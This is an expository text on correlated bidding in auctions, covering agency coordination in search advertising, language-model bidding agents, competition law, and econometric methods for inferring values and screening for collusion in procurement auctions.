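Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023), in *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, looked for coordination directly in a large search engine's internal records from 2010 and 2011. The sample contained 71 popular keywords on which a single agency bid for exactly two advertisers. Comparing repeated auctions for each keyword, they found that coordination fitted the bids better than competition in 55% of cases. Their upper bound on the search engine's loss was between 5.3% and 10.4% of the revenue expected under competition, and they attributed about three quarters of the loss to independent advertisers who lowered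 their own bids. The true loss may be smaller, because only a range for a client's value can be inferred from bids that its agency has lowered.

Advertisers bidding on the same keyword often share an agency. In January 2017, agencies placed at least one advertisement on 1,102 of 2,113 popular American keywords on Google. On 41% of those 1,102 keywords, at least two advertisers bid through the same agency or network.

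### Copies of one program

Firms that buy the same bidding program don't necessarily coordinate. Suppose each copy receives only its own client's value and bids half of it. If the values are independent, so are the bids, and bidding half is the ordinary equilibrium in the two-bidder baseline auction. The bids become correlated if the copies also learn from the same record of past prices, as the Hedge programs did, but this could also happen with different programs that use the same record.

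The supplier can lower prices without correlating the bids. If it makes every copy of its program bid a quarter of its client's value, the two bids remain independent, but revenue falls from 1/3 to 1/6 and each client's average profit rises from 1/6 to 1/4. A supplier that charges a share of its clients' profits would gain as well. But a client can gain by overriding the program and bidding more, like the bidders who bid a quarter of their values after tails. The low bids last only if clients leave the program alone or can't see what it is doing.

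An agency gains when its clients pay less, but a platform that sells advertising space and also bids for its customers collects the prices they pay, so it may prefer higher prices. The American Economic Association reported in an article on Decarolis and Rovigatti's work that some platforms were considering bidding tools as a way for advertisers to bypass agencies. Decarolis warned in the article that this could help platforms keep their monopoly power.

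### One trained model

Bidders who use the same trained model can submit correlated bids even if their true values are unrelated, because copies of the model may misjudge an item in the same way. Suppose bidders in a second-price auction have independent, normally distributed values with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. They don't know their values exactly, so each bids a model's estimate, which has an error with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that the errors are independent if the bidders use different models, but identical for a given item if they all use one model. Using one model then gives any two bids a correlation of 0.2.

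| Bidders | Models | Average price | Winner's average value | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Different | 87.4 | 110.1 | 23 |
| 2 | Same | 88.7 | 111.3 | 23 |
| 10 | Different | 122.4 | 127.5 | 5 |
| 10 | Same | 120.0 | 130.8 | 11 |

A shared mistake raises or lowers all the bids together, so the bidder with the highest value still wins. When the mistakes are separate, the winner is often a bidder whose model was too optimistic, and this effect is larger when there are many bidders. With ten bidders, sharing a model doubles the winner's profit. With two, it makes almost no difference to the winner, and the seller gains a little. Bidders who knew how inaccurate their models were would move each estimate towards the average before bidding. That would change the prices, but the comparison between shared and separate models would be much the same.

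Real copies of a model lie somewhere between these extremes, since they also receive different instructions and their answers vary at random.

### Measurements on language-model bidders

Sheng and Guo, whose AffMyerson auction uses the correlation between bids to set prices, also examined where that correlation comes from. They asked a language model for each brand's bid in a separate call, so no agent saw a rival's bid. Each call contained a profile of the brand, the shopping conversation and a description of current demand at one of five levels, from very weak to very strong. All brands received the same demand level, which changed between scenarios. Sheng and Guo then measured how closely two brands' bids moved together across scenarios for the same conversation.

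The experiments tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with seven sets of instructions, and the larger GPT-4o with one of those sets. Bids could range from 0 to 200 cents.

| Instructions | Correlation | Share of bids at 10 cents or less |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in words | 0.78 | 13% |
| Facts, plus a description in words of how shoppers become buyers | 0.74 | 6% |
| Numbers on how shoppers become buyers | 0.41 | 46% |
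| The same numbers, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.06 | 80% |
| Demand as a number, bids with decimals | 0.09 | 84% |
| Demand as a number, with less random variation in answers | −0.03 | 88% |
| Behavioural traits of the brand (used in the main experiment) | 0.66 | 24% |
| Demand as a number, bids with decimals, GPT-4o | 0.36 | 88% |

Bids were correlated among agents that judged the conversation from facts in words, but hardly at all among agents told to calculate step by step. One likely reason is that the calculating agents bunched their bids near zero, with a median of 5 cents, which left little room for demand to move them. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's bids were bunched just as much and still had a correlation of 0.36. The calculating agents also responded to differences between conversations. One brand's average bid was 6.7 times as high when the user was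 ready to buy as when the user only wanted information. With facts in words, the agents bid about the same in both cases.

In the main experiment, the correlation of 0.66 came almost entirely from the shared demand signal. It fell to 0.16 when Sheng and Guo subtracted the average bid at each demand level, and to −0.01 when they compared only bids on the same conversation at the same level. The agents' bids were therefore like the florists', which are independent for anyone who knows the date.

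This result doesn't rule out shared mistakes. If the model misread a conversation the same way every time, the error would be part of the average bid for that conversation, which the calculation removes. The experiment has no true values to compare with the bids, so it can't separate a shared mistake from a sensible shared judgement. It also used the same model for both brands, so it can't show whether bids from different models would have been less correlated.

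*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small correlation of 0.053 between the unexplained parts of bids from copies of one model, and almost none, 0.0001, between different models. If bids are normally distributed, correlation this weak has little direct effect on revenue. In these experiments, what the agents read and how they were told to use it mattered much more than whether they were copies of one model.

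### Competition law

Under competition law, the main question is whether rivals agreed to restrict competition, which is hard to establish when each has separately hired the same agent. Decarolis and Rovigatti concluded in 2021 that an agency doesn't break American or European competition law by coordinating its clients' bids, because it is an independent firm that decides on its own how to bid. Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues took the same view in 2023.

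Both papers allow for exceptions. Advertisers could be liable if they hired the same agency explicitly to coordinate their bids, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke cartel. European rules on joint purchasing could also apply if an agency were so large that its coordination reduced the search engine's revenue enough to worsen its service.

Advertisers who deal with each other directly take a greater legal risk. Decarolis and Rovigatti cite the US Federal Trade Commission's case against 1-800 Contacts, an online seller of contact lenses, over agreements with at least 14 rivals that limited bidding on brand names. An appeals court overturned the Commission's decision in 2021, so even a written agreement about search bids may be legal.

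More recent American law on shared algorithms deals mostly with sellers who use the same pricing software. In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same program, because their separate decisions to buy it did not restrain trade. A California law in force since January 2026 covers software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using such software as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids pressuring another firm to adopt the software's recommended prices. A program that each firm runs only on its own data seems to fall outside that definition, as does a language model that gives rivals similar advice without using their data.

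## Inferring values from bids and testing for independence

Sellers and regulators can usually see the bids but not how much each bidder valued the item. In a second-price auction with private values this hardly matters, because bidders bid their values. In a first-price auction, bidders bid below their values by an amount that depends on the competition they expect. To recover the values, an analyst has to work out that amount, which depends on how the bids are correlated.

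### Two formulas

The formula that converts bids into values becomes simple when a bidder faces n − 1 rivals with the same bid distribution and all bids are independent:

value = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) × g(b)).

Here G(b) is the share of all bids at or below b, and g(b) is the density of bids at b. In the baseline example with two bidders, a bid of 0.4 has G = 0.8 and g = 2, so the bidder's inferred value is 0.8.

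Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong turned this formula into a method for real data in 2000. The analyst first estimates G and g from the recorded bids, then uses them to convert each bid into an estimated value. The distribution of these estimated values is the estimate of the value distribution. Hickman, Hubbard and Sağlam, in *Structural Econometric Methods in Auctions*, call the method a landmark, mainly because the analyst doesn't have to solve for the equilibrium. With earlier methods, the analyst had to assume a family of value distributions and often had to recompute the equilibrium bids for every trial set of parameters.

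The method is least reliable for the highest bids. Standard density estimates are too low near the edge of the data because there are no observations beyond it. Underestimating the bid density g makes the estimated value too high, so Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong discard the bids closest to the edges.

Li, Perrigne and Vuong (2002), in *Structural Estimation of the Affiliated Private Value Auction Model*, extended the method to affiliated values. The chance of winning now has to come from auctions in which the bidder made the same bid:

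value = b + G(b|b) / g(b|b).

G(m|b) is the probability that the highest rival bid is at most m, given that the bidder bids b, and g(m|b) is the corresponding density. If bids are independent, neither depends on b, so the two formulas agree.

### What the wrong formula does

The two collectors whose values share a fashion component, S + T, bid 2/3 of their values. Suppose an analyst has a very large number of their bids and applies both formulas.

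| Collector's value | Bid | Estimate assuming independence | Estimate from the conditional formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 1.50 |
| 1.75 | 1.17 | 3.75 | 1.75 |

Across all auctions, 87.5% of bids are below 1 and the density of bids at 1 is 0.75, so the independence formula gives a collector who bids 1 an estimated value of 1 + 0.875/0.75 = 2.17, although no collector's value can exceed 2. In auctions where a collector bids 1, the rival bids less 75% of the time, and the density of the rival's bids at 1 is 1.5. The conditional formula therefore gives 1 + 0.75/1.5 = 1.5.

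A collector with a high value knows that the rival's value is probably high too, and that a lower bid would often lose. An analyst using the independence formula judges that risk from all bids instead. Few of them are close to 1, so the analyst assumes that a collector bidding near 1 could bid less at little risk, and wrongly concludes that only someone with a great deal to lose would bid that much.

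Averaged over all bids, the independence formula gives a value of 1.33 instead of the true 1, and it doubles the estimated gap between value and bid from 1/3 to 2/3. Analysts usually check the method by testing whether estimated values rise with bids. The estimates do rise here, so an analyst who looked only at one bidder's bids would find nothing wrong.

Suppose the seller uses these estimates to set a reserve price in a second-price auction, and the item is worthless to the seller. Myerson's formula gives a reserve of 0.82, which earns 0.830, slightly less than the 0.833 the seller would get with no reserve. The best reserve is 0.6, which earns 0.851. The estimates are correct around 0.82, so the whole error comes from ignoring the correlation when choosing the reserve.

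The inflated estimates matter more if the item is worth 1 to the seller. A seller who relied on them would set a reserve of 1.86, because the estimated chance that a given collector's value exceeds that amount is 18%, although the true chance is 1%. At that reserve, the item sells in 2% of auctions, and the seller gains 0.017 on average compared with keeping it. With the best reserve, 1.29, the item sells in 38% of auctions and the average gain is 0.133.

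A seller can avoid these errors without estimating the whole joint distribution of values. Hickman and colleagues report that Li, Perrigne and Vuong (2003) expressed the seller's revenue under affiliation directly in terms of bids, so the analyst needs only the conditional formula to search for the best reserve price.

### Features that only the bidders see

Bids can be correlated even when bidders' private information is independent, because the bidders may all know something about the item that the analyst doesn't, as the florists all know the date. Economists call this unobserved heterogeneity.

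Suppose both collectors know T, so that each bids T + S/2. Their bids then have a correlation of 0.8 across auctions, and values exceed bids by 1/4 on average. The independence formula gives an average gap of 3/4. The conditional formula gives the correct average here because each collector's own taste is uniform, but it assigns only one value to each bid. It gives a value of 1 for a bid of 0.75, although the collector's value could be anything from 0.75 to 1.25.

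Krasnokutskaya (2004), in *Identification and Estimation in Highway Procurement Auctions Under Unobserved Auction Heterogeneity*, studied Michigan auctions for road maintenance contracts, in which the lowest bid wins. Firms usually visit the site before bidding, so they know about local conditions that don't appear in the state's records. In her model, a firm's cost is a common component that every bidder knows, multiplied by a private component. For a group of similar contracts, she compared the average mark-up over cost under three sets of assumptions.

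| Assumption about costs | Estimated average mark-up |
|---|---|
| Independent private costs | 15% |
| Affiliated private costs | 11% |
| Independent private costs, plus a component that all bidders know | 7% |

In Krasnokutskaya's simulations, the errors from ignoring the common component became significant once the correlation between costs reached about 0.3. The published version, *Identification and Estimation of Auction Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2011), attributes 34% of the variation in costs to private information.

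Her method needs two bids from each auction. In the collectors' case, where the common part is added instead of multiplied, the two bids are T + S₁/2 and T + S₂/2. The parts that differ are independent, so the covariance between the bids is the variance of T, 1/12. Half the average squared difference between the bids is the variance of S/2, 1/48. A theorem by Ignacy Kotlarski extends this from variances to whole distributions. The analyst can then apply the independence formula to the private part alone. The method recovers the distributions of T and S but not their values in any particular auction.

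If the private parts are correlated, the method attributes what they share to the common component and underestimates mark-ups. Analysts can test for this when an auction has at least four bidders. Dividing one bid by another cancels the common component, so if the private parts are independent, the ratio of two bids should be independent of the ratio of two others.

*Unobserved Heterogeneity in Auctions* (Haile and Kitamura, 2018) reviews several other ways to deal with the hidden feature. None is best in every case, because each replaces the missing information with a different assumption.

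| What the analyst uses | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Two bids per auction | The feature scales every bidder's value equally, and private parts are independent |
| Three bids per auction | The feature has a limited number of levels, and values are independent given the feature |
| Number of bidders | Better items always attract more bidders, and something else affects entry but not values |
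| Seller's reserve price | The seller sees the feature and sets a higher reserve for better items |

The first two approaches fail if values remain correlated once the hidden feature is known. The third allows such correlation, but it assumes that the feature can be inferred almost exactly from the number of bidders.

Armstrong (2013), in *Bounds in auctions with unobserved heterogeneity*, finds that estimates that ignore the hidden feature can still put bounds on several quantities of interest, although the direction of the error is known only in a few restrictive cases.

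### What bids cannot settle

Two different explanations can fit the same bids exactly. The collectors who don't know T bid 2/3 of S + T. Another pair of collectors might both know T and have values of 2T/3 + 4S/3. Each would bid 2T/3 plus half of 4S/3, which is the same bid. A first-price auction earns 7/9 with either pair. Switching to a second-price auction would raise revenue to 5/6 with the first pair and leave it unchanged with the second, but the seller could not tell which pair it has from any amount of data on their first-price bids.

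According to Hickman and colleagues, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Quang Vuong found that for any common-value model, in which bidders are unsure what the item is worth, some model with affiliated private values produces the same bids. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs evidence beyond the bids, such as changes in the number of bidders that are unrelated to the item's value.

Studies of Michigan's highway auctions have reached three different conclusions. Krasnokutskaya explained the correlation between bids mostly by conditions that all the firms knew about. Hickman and colleagues describe a study by Timothy Hubbard, Tong Li and Harry Paarsch that found strong affiliation between firms' private costs. If costs were private, firms should bid more aggressively when their competitors are close to the site, but Paulo Somaini found that they did not. He concluded that costs were partly common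 and that firms' private information was highly correlated. The studies use different samples and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a reserve price or a change of format that suits one explanation may not suit another.

The records may also omit some bids. If bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, the price in a second-price auction is enough to recover that distribution. But if two bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1 and always equal, the price is also uniform between 0 and 1. An analyst who assumed independence would treat it as the lower of two independent values and infer an average value of 2/3 instead of 1/2. If one value were always 1 minus the other, the analyst would infer 1/3.

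Susan Athey and Philip Haile showed in 2002 that missing bids limit what can be inferred about affiliated values. According to Hickman and colleagues, the two highest bids in a first-price auction with symmetric bidders reveal the joint distribution of the two highest values. But if even one bid is missing, the joint distribution of all the values cannot be identified without further assumptions. This is a particular problem in ascending auctions, where nobody learns how high the winner would have gone.

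An analyst who sees only winning bids can infer even less about values without knowing what information bidders had. The lower limit on winning bids derived by Bergemann and colleagues also helps to infer values. Suppose two bidders have a pure common value, and winning bids are uniform between 0 and 1/3. The value may be uniform between 0 and 1/3 and known to both bidders, or uniform between 0 and 1, with bidders receiving the independent signals that produce the lowest prices. It can't be uniform between 0 and a number above 1, because winning bids would then have to be higher.

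A seller may be able to act on such limits without knowing the values exactly. *Bounds on Revenue Distributions in Counterfactual Auctions with Reserve Prices* (Tang, 2008) uses first-price bids to calculate the range of revenue that a different reserve or format could produce. The method allows for affiliated signals and for both private and common values. The seller can then compare the ranges.

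### How much data dependence requires

One bidder's record contains no information about dependence, as in Myerson's example with values of 10 and 100. Even complete records of every bidder don't help unless the analyst knows which bids came from the same auction. For the same reason, one bid per auction may not be enough to separate common costs from private ones, as Krasnokutskaya notes.

Detecting a weak correlation takes many auctions. As a rule of thumb, an analyst needs about 8/ρ² auctions for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of ρ with the usual 5% significance test, or about 30 auctions for a correlation of 0.5 and 800 for a correlation of 0.1.

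Measuring the dependence well enough to use the conditional formula takes more data. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 auctions with two similar bidders and divides the range of bids into 20 bands. Under independence, the 2,000 bids average 100 per band. The conditional formula requires the density of pairs of bids, which fall into 400 combinations of bands with an average of about five observations each. Adding bidders doesn't make the data sparser if they are all alike, because the formula needs only the bidder's own bid and the highest rival bid. But if bidders belong to several types, the analyst has to track the highest bid of each type.

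One remedy is to assume a simple form for the dependence. Hubbard, Li and Paarsch used copulas, which are functions that combine marginal distributions into a joint one, and for the dependence they estimated only its strength. In large samples, estimating the joint distribution then takes no more data than estimating a marginal distribution. Their simulations gave good results even when they chose the wrong copula, although a single measure of strength can't describe every pattern of dependence, such as variables that are independent in pairs but not as a group.

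Independence also lets an analyst reuse data. With 100 auctions and three bidders, the analyst can combine bidders' values from different auctions, which gives a million combinations. If the values are correlated, only the 100 combinations that occurred are valid. *Learning Utilities and Equilibria in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2020) proves that when values are independent, the number of sampled auctions needed to find approximate equilibria of a first-price auction is roughly proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of bidders and ε is the acceptable error.

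A seller who wants a single reserve price for all bidders needs much less data, because the revenue from any such reserve depends only on the two highest bids. *Learning Reserve Prices in Second-Price Auctions* (Jin, Lu and Xiao, 2019) shows that, for values between 0 and 1, the seller needs a number of past auctions roughly proportional to 1/ε², regardless of how many bidders there are or how their bids are correlated. Learning Myerson's auction for n independent bidders takes about n times as many. When the paper was written, it was still an open question how much data a seller would need to learn the best auction for correlated bidders.

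### Testing for independence

Competition authorities use dependence between bids as evidence of collusion. Bajari and Ye (2003) derived two testable conditions that bids must satisfy if firms with different costs are competing.

The first is conditional independence. Once the analyst has accounted for all public information about the firms' costs, such as each firm's distance from a building site, the remaining differences in their bids should be independent. A cartel can violate this condition if its members submit phantom bids, which are meant to lose and create only the appearance of competition.

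The second condition is exchangeability. A firm's bid should depend on its rivals' costs but not on who the rivals are. If two rivals swapped costs, the firm should bid the same. A firm that bids aggressively when an outsider has a site nearby, but not when a particular competitor does, may be colluding with that competitor.

Hidden features of the item can produce false alarms in the first test. The collectors who both know T compete fully, but their bids still have a correlation of 0.8, so an analyst who has not accounted for T would suspect them of collusion. According to Krasnokutskaya, Bajari and Ye rely on the number of bidders to capture such features, but she found a substantial common component even among auctions with the same number of bidders.

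Incomplete records can also create correlation. If an analyst has only the two highest bids, the highest always limits the second-highest. With two independent bidders whose bids are uniform, the higher and lower bids have a correlation of 0.5. Two papers deal with both this problem and hidden features. *Identification of Auction Models Using Order Statistics* (2022) needs three consecutive bids in the ranking, or two and an outside variable related to the hidden feature. Eric Mbakop's *Identification of auctions with incomplete bid data* (2021) needs any five of the ranked bids, or three and such a variable. Both papers assume that the hidden feature has a finite number of levels and that values are independent once it is known, so neither method can test that assumption without more data.

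Testing many pairs of firms adds false alarms. Twenty firms make 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would flag nine or ten of them on average even if all the firms bid independently.

Passing the test is not proof of competition, since a software supplier can lower all its clients' bids without correlating them.

### Looking for missing bids

Another approach, which doesn't require independence, tests whether firms could have earned more by bidding differently. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) reports that Japanese procurement auctions often had surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bid.

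A competing firm would not leave such a gap. Suppose a firm raised all its bids by 1%. It would be paid 1% more on every contract it still won, and would lose only the contracts where a rival had bid within 1% of it. If it lost fewer than about 1% of the contracts it wins, the increase would be profitable even if its costs were zero. If its profit were at most 10% of the price, the increase would be profitable unless it lost at least 9% of them.

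The firm could raise all its bids without using any information, so this argument holds whatever the firm knew about the contract or its rivals. The tests by Chassang and colleagues therefore work even when contracts have hidden features, which the test of conditional independence does not allow for. Bergemann and colleagues derive their lower limit on prices from a similar change in bids, in which a bidder raises all its low bids.

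Only extreme gaps are inconsistent with competition, so the screen can miss a cartel that deliberately places some losing bids close to the winner's. It can also flag firms that aren't colluding. A firm that bids by rule of thumb may forgo profit, and one that wants a contract for the experience may gain more from winning than the price it receives.

Patterns in who wins are also ambiguous. Cartels often take turns winning or let the current contractor keep the work, but competition can produce the same patterns. A firm that has just won a contract may have less spare capacity and bid higher on the next one, and a current contractor may have lower costs. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, separate these explanations by looking at auctions in which the winning and losing bids were almost the same. If firms compete, chance largely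 determines which of two nearly equal bids wins, so narrow winners and losers should have similar backlogs and be equally likely to hold the current contract. If narrow winners still tend to have smaller backlogs or hold the current contract, differences in cost are an unlikely explanation.
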